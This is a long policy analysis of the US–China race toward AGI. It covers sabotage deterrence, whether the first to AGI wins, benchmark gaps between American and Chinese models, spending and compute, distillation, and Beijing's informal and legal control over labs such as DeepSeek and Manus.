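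Deterring a rival by threatening sabotage is harder than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, but sabotage has to come before a project succeeds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a government might bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous system there. Both governments would also have to believe in the threat beforehand, and one of them might not understand it.

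Better security could make the arrangement more dangerous. If AI helped developers find and fix weaknesses in their software, cyberattacks might stop working and leave missiles as the only credible threat. Karl Mueller discusses a different problem, with secret sabotage, in the Perry World House collection. The victim may be unable to identify the culprit, and therefore unable to credibly threaten punishment. That could tempt states to attack projects that pose little danger.

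Sabotage would probably delay superintelligence without preventing it. Chips and training methods keep improving, so much smaller data centres, which are easier to hide, may eventually be enough. A delay could still give researchers and governments useful time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves further study, but they can't tell whether sabotage would be more likely to lead to nuclear war than the race it is meant to stop.

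### Does the first to AGI win?

Supporters of racing, many of their critics and the proponents of MAIM all take seriously the idea that the first country to build AGI or superintelligence could dominate the rest. In *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He imagines drone swarms, impenetrable missile defence and hacking that cripples armed forces, along with economic growth that could reach tens of percent a year.

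The five mechanisms in the CNAS study are a useful test of this, because a technical breakthrough would have to work through at least one of them to give a country power.

AGI could make the leading country much richer, but in Sytsma's model a modest lead can either grow by itself or erode. A country with slightly weaker AI might benefit more than the leader if it had better factories and used the technology more widely.

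The leading country might use AGI to shape what people around the world read and believe. But James Fearon, a political scientist writing for Perry World House, thinks AGI would also help small groups spread distrust, which could weaken the leading country's own government.

Fearon does not expect AGI to end the mutual vulnerability that nuclear weapons create, because an attacker would have to destroy almost all of its enemy's weapons in an operation it could never fully rehearse. The defender could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, use decoys or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. If Fearon is right, AGI would not provide the decisive advantage that *The Manhattan Trap* describes, since Katzke and Futerman accept that this advantage would require defeating nuclear deterrence.

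Even with AGI, a country would also need large numbers of drones and other weapons to win a conventional war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that slow progress in robotics could limit how quickly it could build them. They also argue that dominance may require a very large lead, which is hard to keep when rivals can steal a model or train on its outputs. The present American lead of some months would matter much more if AI began improving itself very rapidly, but that would also make AI harder to control.

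**Loss of control.** This could harm both countries, including the one that had won.

AGI could cause social and political strain in the country that builds it, for instance by putting many people out of work. CNAS recommends that the US government prepare programmes to cushion such effects before they damage social cohesion.

These mechanisms leave dominance possible but far from automatic. CNAS adds that AGI might not arrive at a single moment that other governments could observe, so the race might have no clear end. It also advises Washington to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first, advice that would make little sense if coming second meant certain defeat.

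Mueller points out that fear of a disarming attack might still provoke a war even if such an attack were technically impossible. Fearon's argument therefore weakens the reason for racing more than it reduces the danger of war.

### The case for racing anyway

People who favour a race can accept many of these risks and still argue that holding back alone would be worse. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this in a formula where a country's security is its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a number for how intense the rivalry is. A country that pauses while its rival continues becomes less secure. The formula leaves out the chance of catastrophe, so it assumes the point that critics dispute. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might reason similarly and tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control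 because falling behind seemed unacceptable.

The worry that China might not hold back is reasonable. In some cases that Roussel and colleagues modelled, the leader pauses for fear of a catastrophe, and the follower takes the chance to overtake. Whatever Beijing intends, founders such as DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng want AGI and might continue through an American pause. This is a good argument against stopping alone, but both anti-racing papers mainly favour international agreements. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS, but this is still far from an agreement that either side could verify.

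Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, argues that moving faster could be safer. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when governments are unsure what their rivals can do. Faster development would shorten that period. But she assumes that governments could observe each other's progress reasonably well, and a race gives them strong reasons to hide it.

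A better argument for racing is that a lead gives the leader more time to work on safety. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this, since a leader with a bigger advantage can take more precautions. But the lead in the model is fixed from the start. In a real race, extra American effort might provoke extra Chinese effort and leave the gap unchanged. According to Katzke and Futerman, a wider gap would give China more reason to attack.

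An American lead over China is also shared among several companies. OpenAI's closest competitors are Anthropic and Google, so if it spent six months on safety, it could lose its position to one of them long before a Chinese lab caught up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews research by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which found that dividing an industry's resources among more competitors shifts them towards speed. The United States could use its lead for safety only if its companies slowed down together. In September 2026, the heads of all three said they wanted to do this.

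## Does state sponsorship speed up AI research?

Chinese AI models have improved quickly, and the Chinese government supports their developers in many ways, but that support may not explain the improvement. Chinese labs also have private investors, skilled engineers and American models to learn from. Crediting the state requires knowing how far the labs have come, what they had to work with, and how they would have done without state support. There is good evidence on the first two questions, but evidence on the third comes mostly from studies of other Chinese companies and from earlier state projects.

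### What the state provides and what it costs

The clearest benefit of state sponsorship is electricity. China generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024, more than twice as much as the United States, after decades of state-directed investment in power stations and transmission lines. A Chinese lab that can get chips can usually power them, whereas American developers may wait years for a grid connection.

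Local governments also discount electricity. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut power bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. The discounts partly offset a cost that Beijing had created by discouraging technology companies from buying Nvidia's chips. The Chinese chips needed 30% to 50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20 to do the same work, and the companies had complained about the cost.

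The state also trains engineers. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of DeepSeek's researchers in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025) and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. Public universities had trained them, though DeepSeek, a private company, decided what they worked on.

Government buyers can help too. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) studied Chinese facial recognition companies that won police contracts. Companies whose contracts gave them access to much more surveillance footage went on to produce more software than the others, both for commercial customers and for the government. This is good evidence that public contracts can speed up product development, but the state had an unusual amount of the data that facial recognition needs, and it has no similar advantage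 in computer code or mathematics.

China's data-centre construction shows how state support can go wrong. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that Chinese developers had announced more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024, and cited estimates in Chinese media that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was idle. Some owners had little experience of AI, and many sites were in remote regions with cheap power, too far from customers for services that need quick responses. China could therefore have a surplus of data centres while still being short of advanced chips.

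Pressure to use Chinese chips can also delay a leading lab. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train the successor to its R1 model on Huawei chips. The training runs kept failing even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training. The technology has since improved, as Meituan's LongCat 2.0 shows, but DeepSeek lost months while its competitors released new models.

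### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of the gap between US and Chinese AI range from near parity to most of a year. Epoch AI combines many standard tests (benchmarks) into one index of capability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, runs its own tests. Stanford University's AI Index, summarised by The Next Web (2026), and Bloomberg Intelligence, summarised in ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), express the gap as a percentage. Artificial Analysis publishes scores on its own index.

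| Estimate | Period | Basis | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to late 2025 | Many benchmarks combined | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | Spring 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| Stanford AI Index | Spring 2026 | People's votes between answers | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | The LiveBench ranking | 6% |
| Artificial Analysis | October 2026 | Nine evaluations, many of them private | 12 points (58 to 46) |

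CAISI's estimate comes from a test of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its method, borrowed from school examinations, gives each model an ability, *θ*, and each task a difficulty, *δ*. The probability that the model solves the task is:

1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts them to a scale on which a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 solved half the time. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

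DeepSeek's own results put its model only about two months behind. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 each scored 96% on problems from a high-school mathematics competition. But on a private CAISI test that involved rewriting programs in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 scored 44%. Developers can train a model on a public test's questions, deliberately or by accident, which can raise its score. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the answer, but it chose its tests before seeing the results.

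The Stanford figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena scores have no natural zero, so percentage differences are hard to interpret. If the best models score around 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, so people would prefer the American answer roughly 56% of the time. Many of the questions are easy enough for both models to answer well, and votes reflect style as well as ability.

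Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how far these measures can diverge. In July 2026 it beat the leading American models in Arena's tests of website design, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described the release as the end of the American advantage. A week later, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In 41 attempts to exploit software flaws, Kimi K3 never took full control of a program, while the best American models did so in about 20. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities.

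A new test can also change the measured gap even when the models stay the same. When Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its index in October, with more private questions and more long scientific tasks, the American lead over the best Chinese model grew from 3 points to 12. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% on the scientific tasks, against 63% for the leader, but it beat every American model on a test of work in a computer terminal. By December the American lead was 18 points. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, while Kimi K3.1 Pro and the new MiniMax M4 both scored 47, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026).

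The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that even a gap measured in months depends on the method used. Suppose a Chinese model released in October scores 47, and the nearest American models scored 45 in March and 50 in June. The lag is seven months if measured against the March model and four months if measured against the June model. Fitting a trend line to each country's models gives a lag between those two figures.

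The private tests are the better guide to a race for AGI, because a system that could do most intellectual work would have to handle unfamiliar problems. On these tests, China is several months behind, and further behind in some skills. Epoch AI found that the lag ranged from 4 to 14 months between 2023 and 2025. If state support gave China a large and growing advantage in speed, the lag should have shrunk more steadily.

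### Spending

American companies spend far more on AI than China's government and companies combined. The American capital spending figures below are from Tom's Hardware and Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), and the estimates for China as a whole are from a June 2025 Bank of America forecast.

| Spender | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | About $410 billion | 2025 |
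| The same four companies | Up to about $740 billion | Plans for 2026 |
| All Chinese AI capital spending | $84–98 billion | 2025 forecast |
| Chinese government share of this | About $56 billion | 2025 forecast |
| China's national AI investment fund | About $8 billion | Total size, launched in 2025 |
| Third phase of China's national chip fund | About $47 billion | Total size, launched in 2024 |

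The Chinese government was forecast to spend about a seventh of what four American companies spent that year. Its two funds will also spread their investments over many years. In February 2025, the Chinese company Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. Amazon plans to spend about four times that amount in 2026.

Such comparisons are rough because Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses, construction costs less in China, and nobody has a full count of what Chinese local governments spend. Bank of America estimated spending by Chinese internet companies at about $24 billion in 2025, less than half the $57 billion forecast cited by the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog. But even if all the Chinese figures were twice as high, the four American companies would still have spent twice as much as China in 2025.

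Private investment in AI companies is even more lopsided, at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China in 2025, according to the Stanford index. Comparing these figures with the 2.7% gap in performance exaggerates China's efficiency. Some of that efficiency is real, but the figures leave out government money and what large companies such as Alibaba spend from their own revenues. A follower also saves money by avoiding approaches that have already failed elsewhere.

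### Compute and the limits on chips

The gap in compute is as wide as the gap in spending. According to Epoch AI estimates from October 2026, reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), the United States had acquired 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022, and 78% of what was added in the first half of 2026. China had about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because its chips are weaker. Epoch AI separately found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

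Chinese sources give a higher figure. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) quotes Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who put China at 21% and the United States at 46% in September 2026. Wu's figures cover computing capacity in general. Epoch AI counted chips designed for AI, so its figures are more relevant to training large models, though they probably miss some smuggled chips.

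China's individual sites are smaller as well. Cottier estimates in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that a Huawei AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world.

Besides restricting purchases of foreign chips, American export controls make it harder for Huawei to produce its own. Advanced chips need precise manufacturing tools and high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor from idling. In Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Venkat Somala estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 because Nvidia's output is growing so quickly.

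Beijing's own limits on Nvidia imports make the shortage worse. Chinese chipmakers learn from each generation they produce, but the shortage means Chinese labs run fewer experiments now. This form of state sponsorship may help Chinese AI in the 2030s, but in 2026 it slows down the country's best researchers.

MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, says it designed its M4 model to run on several kinds of chip, including Huawei's, because it couldn't get enough of any one of them. It also ran short of fast memory, so its engineers changed how the model keeps track of earlier text. The new design needs a quarter as much memory for each piece of text and moves most of the stored data to ordinary solid-state drives. On a Huawei chip with 13% of the computing power of Nvidia's GB300, M4 processed three times as much text as Kimi K3.1 did on the Nvidia chip. Because the two tests used different models,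 the result reflects the quality of MiniMax's design and is a poor comparison of the chips.

The export controls pushed Chinese engineers to look for more efficient methods, and some people conclude from this that the controls have backfired. But American labs also benefit from these methods, especially when Chinese labs publish them, and can apply them to many more chips. A Chinese lab with the same ideas and ten times the compute would almost certainly have a better model.

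### Distillation and how much it explains

Distillation lets Chinese labs make up for some of the compute they lack. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a large "teacher" gave to each possible answer. These probabilities contain more information than the answer alone. For example, if the teacher gives a picture a high probability of being a dog, a lower one of being a wolf and almost none of being a car, the student also learns that the dog looks more like a wolf than a car.

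A company that uses a rival's model over the internet usually sees only text, but it can send the model millions of questions, keep the best answers and train its own model to produce similar ones. The answers might show how to find an error in a program or plan a long task. This saves the cost of hiring experts to write examples and finding out which ones work. Most labs use this method, called distillation, to make cheaper versions of their own larger models, but American companies forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones.

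Chinese labs have almost certainly distilled American models on a large scale. Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American agencies made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies in September, and that some analysts doubt distillation alone explains China's progress.

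Sixteen million exchanges contain far less text than a model learns from in its first stage of training. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the total would be 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, more than 400 times as many. Distillation on this scale could not replace the first stage, but it could matter a great deal in later stages, where a few million good examples can teach a model to reason or use tools.

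The Decoder argues that Kimi K3's weakness in cyberattacks supports the accusations. Publicly available American models have safeguards against helping with such attacks, so a model trained on their answers would see few good examples. Kimi K3 was strong at designing websites, which the American models do freely. This fits the theory, but Moonshot might also have spent less effort on cyberattacks because few customers want them.

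Other evidence suggests that the Chinese labs also did original work. MiniMax could not have learned from Claude's answers how to store a model's memory on cheap drives or keep a training run going across several kinds of chip. It also used a fifth as much compute for reinforcement learning as for initial training. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by attempting tasks and getting rewards for success. A lab that only copied would also find it hard to build a model that beats every American model at anything, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did in the terminal test.

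Nobody has measured how much of China's catch-up comes from distillation. Measuring it would require training the same model with and without answers from American models, and a lab that did this would have little reason to publish the results. The most reasonable guess is that distillation explains much of how Chinese labs reproduce a new skill within months, but little of how they train very large models cheaply. Either way, distillation weakens the argument for state sponsorship, because a private company can do it without a ministry's help.

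### Studies of Chinese subsidies

Studies of Chinese industrial support have found mixed results. *Picking Winners?* (2022), by Lee Branstetter, Guangwei Li and Mengjia Ren, compared the subsidies that China's listed companies reported between 2007 and 2018 with changes in their productivity. The money tended to go to less productive companies, whose productivity then grew more slowly. Subsidies labelled as support for research and innovation did no better. Subsidized companies did employ more people, which suggests that officials were often trying to protect jobs.

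The study can't fully separate the effect of a subsidy from the reason a company got it. If officials rescue companies that are already in trouble, those companies may do badly despite the help. But the money would still be going to weak firms, which is a common complaint about Chinese support for AI.

Tax breaks have done somewhat better. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021), Zhao Chen, Zhikuo Liu and colleagues studied a large tax cut for companies whose research spending passed a fixed share of sales. Many companies reported spending just enough to qualify. The economists estimated that about 24% of the reported research spending was other spending relabeled as research, that the rest was genuine, and that doubling real research spending would raise a company's productivity by 9%.

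The most relevant study, *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024) by Beraja, Yang, Yuchtman and Wenwei Peng, uses data on Chinese government and private venture funds. Between 2000 and 2023, government funds invested about $184 billion in 9,623 AI companies. They spread the money more widely across the country than private investors did and chose companies that looked weaker at the time. Those companies then grew faster than the ones private funds had chosen, and private investors often invested in them after the government did.

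Local officials may have found promising companies that investors in Beijing and Shanghai had overlooked. But weak companies also have more room to grow, and a local government can give contracts to companies it partly owns. The study is evidence that public venture funds help create more AI companies outside the big cities, but not that they lead to better frontier models, since very few of those 9,623 companies have tried to train one.

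### Japan's computers and China's electric cars

In 1982, Japan started a state project, called Fifth Generation, to overtake American computing. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry brought together the country's main electronics companies to build computers that could reason, understand speech and translate languages. The ministry gave the project ten years and spent more than $400 million on it.

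Its planners bet on logic programming, in which people write down facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. The researchers designed special machines that could draw many conclusions at once, and the machines worked. But ordinary commercial computers improved so quickly that they could soon run the same programs more cheaply, and AI research moved towards systems that learn from data. By 1992 the project had few commercial customers, and the ministry offered its software free to anyone.

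The Fifth Generation project had long-term funding, good engineers and cooperation between companies. It failed because officials committed most of the effort to one technical approach before anyone knew which would work. China's AI effort is less vulnerable to this, since its state institutes pursue several approaches and its private labs mostly choose their own. It would become more vulnerable if Beijing combined the institutes and labs into a single project.

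Electric cars are much better evidence that state support can work. In *The Chinese EV Dilemma* (2024), Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that the Chinese government gave the industry about $231 billion between 2009 and 2023, mostly through rebates and tax exemptions for buyers. Support fell from about $13,900 per car in 2018 to about $4,600 in 2023, while sales kept rising. By 2024 almost half of new cars sold in China were electric or plug-in hybrids, and companies such as BYD had become major exporters.

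A lot of the money was wasted. Some companies claimed subsidies for cars they had never built, and hundreds of small manufacturers went out of business. But the government could tie its rebates to battery range and other things that inspectors could measure, and buyers then chose among competing cars. Engineers also knew from the start that an electric car was possible, so their main task was to make it cheaper and better.

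### Where support makes the most difference

Each of these cases resembles a stage of AI. Adoption is closest to electric cars, because officials can see whether a hospital or factory is using a system, and a guaranteed order gives the supplier a reason to improve it. State support also seems useful for training engineers and expanding the electricity supply, since private companies can't capture most of the benefits. State support has been less efficient for data centres, where local officials could count new buildings more easily than useful work.

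The evidence that state sponsorship speeds up frontier AI research is weak. China's best models come mainly from private labs that chose their own methods, and BIGAI, the state institute most committed to AGI, hasn't produced one. These labs may need other things more than money. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been funding.

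State support could matter most for chips. Few private investors would pay for years of inferior chips in the hope of matching Nvidia, so without the state China might never have an independent supply. Whether the support pays off in time depends on when AGI arrives. If it arrives within a few years, Chinese labs will have given up computing power for factories that were not ready in time. If it takes until the 2030s, those factories could give them the computing power that American export controls now deny them.

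## Who controls the results in China?

China's leading labs are mostly private, but Beijing can control a lab without owning it. Officials can stop a founder from leaving the country, cancel the sale of a company or keep a chatbot off the Chinese market. The best cases for judging how far this power goes are DeepSeek, in which state investors own a small share, and Manus, a start-up that had moved to Singapore.

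### DeepSeek's shareholders

In June 2026 DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) in its first funding round with outside investors. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, provided about 20 billion yuan, more than anyone else. Jiang writes in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026) that people had expected a large state chip fund to lead the round.

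Most of the other investors own their DeepSeek shares through a limited partnership. Its general partner makes the decisions, while the other members receive their part of any profit. The general partner is a small company, and Liang owns 99% of it, according to *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026). These investors therefore have no votes. They also promised to keep their holdings for five years unless DeepSeek goes public sooner.

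The national AI fund invested about 980 million yuan, just under 2% of the round, and was the only outside investor that did not have to go through Liang's partnership, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. Company records support this. The official register listed the fund in July as a direct shareholder with about 0.28%, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). The register covers shares but not voting agreements, so the claim that only the fund kept its votes rests on press reports.

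Those votes could not change much. By November the fund had invested again, and 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026) listed these stakes:

| Shareholder | Stake | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| A partnership registered in Ningbo | 49.7% | Probably Liang |
| Liang Wenfeng | 25.6% | Liang |
| Partnership for the October investors | 17.3% | Liang's company |
| Partnership for the June investors | 7.0% | Liang's company |
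| National AI fund | 0.39% | The state |

IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) cites an estimate that Liang owns 67.4% of DeepSeek directly and indirectly, which would mean he owns most of the Ningbo partnership. If he also manages the partnership, he controls every vote except the fund's.

The fund may gain more from information than from voting. Chinese company law lets a direct shareholder read meeting minutes and financial reports, and ask to inspect the accounts. Investors in the partnerships have no such rights against DeepSeek itself. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) found that the company told these investors little.

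State-owned investors supplied about 27% of the money in DeepSeek's second funding round, up from 2% in June. The round raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) in October. The AI fund put in another 1 billion yuan, and China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and the investment banks CICC and CITIC Securities each put in between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reported these details, and the Chinese technology site 智东西 summarised them.

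The state still owns only a small part of DeepSeek. The October round sold about 17.4% of the company, of which the state bought about 4.7 percentage points. With what the fund bought in June, the state holds roughly 5%, almost all of it through a partnership that gives it no vote. Liang's company holds only 0.0001% of the October partnership but makes its decisions as general partner.

The state investors don't seem to have had much bargaining power either. DeepSeek had more offers than it could accept, vetted the names that fund managers submitted, and told investors who wanted better terms that the terms were not negotiable. One state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from joining such a structure.

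Beijing may have more influence when DeepSeek tries to sell shares to the public. 刘 reports that the company plans to file for a Shanghai listing by the end of 2026 and begin trading in 2027. The exchange and the securities regulator would both have to approve the listing, and Liang's 67% would not prevent officials from blocking it. Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, was also a private company with a powerful founder, Jack Ma. In 2020 he criticised Chinese regulators in a speech, and officials stopped Ant's listing shortly before trading was to begin.

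### How Beijing undid the sale of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent that can browse the web and write reports on its own. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. When the agent drew wide attention in March 2025, Chinese state media and Wuhan's government called it "the next DeepSeek", according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group.

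The following month Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, invested $75 million in Manus. The US government had begun restricting American investment in Chinese AI companies that January, so Manus had a strong reason to stop being a Chinese company. By July it had moved to Singapore. It closed its offices in China, dismissed most of its Chinese employees outside the core team and blocked users in China from its website. The move also made it easier for Manus to use American models such as Claude, and could have helped it get Nvidia chips.

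Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for about $2 billion. Chinese officials said they would review the sale because Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology. They also barred its two co-founders from leaving the country, according to a Financial Times report cited in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026). On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's central planning agency, blocked the purchase and ordered the parties to unwind it. By then, Manus employees had joined Meta's AI team and earlier investors had received their money.

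Meta had insisted that the purchase was legal, but it complied with China's order. By June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, as Lee (2026) reports in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*. In August Manus told some users that it would delete data they had created since the sale, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Tencent and other early investors were negotiating to buy the company back for at least what Meta had paid. Tencent would be the largest shareholder but would not have control.

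The founders' treatment changed as the deal with Meta was unwound. 信報財經新聞's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*, citing the Financial Times, reported in August that Beijing planned to lift the travel ban and that the chief executive, Xiao Hong, had told employees he would soon return to Singapore. Regulators had also told Manus they would leave its business alone once it had separated from Meta. *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (Yu, 2026) reports that by October the company was again competing in China's market for AI agents, backed by $500 million.

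Beijing never took ownership of Manus. It decided who could not own the company, and private investors worked out the rest.

### Chinese technology in foreign companies

The commission acted under 2021 rules on the security review of foreign investment. These rules cover "important information technology" that may affect national security, without listing particular technologies, and let officials reverse a sale after it has closed. *The Manus Decision* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that export controls would have been less useful because China's list of controlled technologies did not specifically include large language models or AI agents, and because the controls gave officials no power to undo a completed purchase. The draft list that Beijing published in October would add both technologies.

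Butterfly Effect's Chinese entity no longer existed, and the company that Meta bought belonged to a structure in the Cayman Islands and Singapore. According to Morgan Lewis, the commission looked beyond this structure to where engineers had developed the technology, where they had gained their expertise and how the intellectual property had left China. A firm registered abroad can therefore remain subject to Beijing's authority if its technology began in China. Buying only part of a company may not avoid a review, since the rules also cover investments that give a foreigner "material influence" over a firm's staff, finances, technology or operations.

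This puts founders in a difficult position, because the more authority Beijing establishes over a company in Singapore, the more reason Washington has to treat the company as Chinese and restrict American investment in it.

Beijing's practical power depends on what founders and buyers still have in China. The Manus founders were in the country when officials stopped them from leaving, and Meta, the buyer, sells a lot of advertising to Chinese exporters. Officials would have had less leverage if the founders and their families had lived abroad and the buyer had no Chinese business. Gordon suggests that some founders may now set up overseas from the start, which would also weaken Beijing's claim to the technology.

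The Manus case is better evidence of Beijing's control over companies than of its control over frontier models. Manus built its agent on other developers' models, including American ones, and its loss would not have set back China's attempts to build AGI. Beijing may have acted mainly to discourage other companies from following Manus. The order also came too late to keep everything from Meta, whose staff had worked with the Manus team for months. A government worried about losing a decisive AI system would have to stop the transfer before it happened.

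### Travel and American money

Chinese law lets officials keep people in the country. The exit and entry law allows ministries to block the departure of citizens who might endanger national security or national interests. Under the state secrets law, people whose jobs give them access to classified information need permission to travel abroad. That law would not normally cover an AI researcher at a private company unless the work was classified.

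Informal controls reach further than formal ones. DeepSeek employees began handing in their passports in March 2025, soon after the release of R1, and by May 2026 other private AI companies were asking top researchers to do the same, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. The companies said the researchers might know state or commercial secrets. Some presented the request as company policy and others as government guidance. Chinese law forbids illegally withholding a passport, but an employee who complained would be challenging their employer and possibly the security services.

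Chinese officials have also warned leading AI entrepreneurs against visiting the United States. The Wall Street Journal reported that the officials feared leaks, American purchases of valuable technology, and that the US government might detain an executive to use in negotiations. Such a warning leaves no document that a lawyer could contest, and officials can drop it at any time.

The limits on American investment also mix formal and informal rules. The 2021 security review is written law and applies to foreign investors in general. In late April 2026 the planning commission and other agencies went further, telling companies including Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance to refuse American money unless they first got clearance. Bloomberg reported at about the same time that Beijing was only considering a formal approval rule, so the April order was an instruction to particular firms.

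Companies have good reason to obey such an instruction even without a published rule. Moonshot and several others were considering moving their legal registration back to mainland China, partly because officials had signalled that companies registered abroad would find it harder to list on Chinese exchanges. Turning down American money is also easier than it used to be. DeepSeek raised more than 156 billion yuan in two rounds, and the investors whose names are known are almost all Chinese.

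### Powers Beijing already has

Several broader laws would help the state if it wanted a lab's model, data or cooperation. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and assist intelligence work "in accordance with the law". Intelligence agencies can ask a company for help, and the company must keep secret what it learns about their work. Because of this secrecy, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that the agencies have not used the law on AI labs.

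The Data Security Law of 2021 defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, which seems broad enough to include a model's weights. Companies must cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate crimes, provided the agencies have gone through an approval process. The law also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without the Chinese government's permission. A separate law lets the state requisition civilian property during a military mobilisation, and data centres would be obvious candidates.

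Beijing could therefore plausibly use these laws to take a private lab's best model, though no published case shows officials doing so. An agency that obtained the model's files would still need chips to run it and engineers who understood how to improve it.

**Party committees.** The Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation in any workplace with at least three full members, and company law requires firms to accommodate its activities. In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses major decisions before management makes them. In a private company, its formal role is weaker. It encourages the firm to obey the law and follow Party policy, recruits members and keeps in touch with employees. It can also tell officials what the firm is doing, and a founder who wants permits or public contracts has reason to listen to it. But a committee's existence alone is poor evidence that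 the Party chooses a lab's research.

A small shareholding can give the state more power over a company than the size of the stake suggests. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Beijing has used such holdings, known as "golden shares", mostly to supervise what media and internet companies publish. The AI fund's 0.39% stake in DeepSeek is similarly small, but its reported terms include neither a board seat nor a veto.

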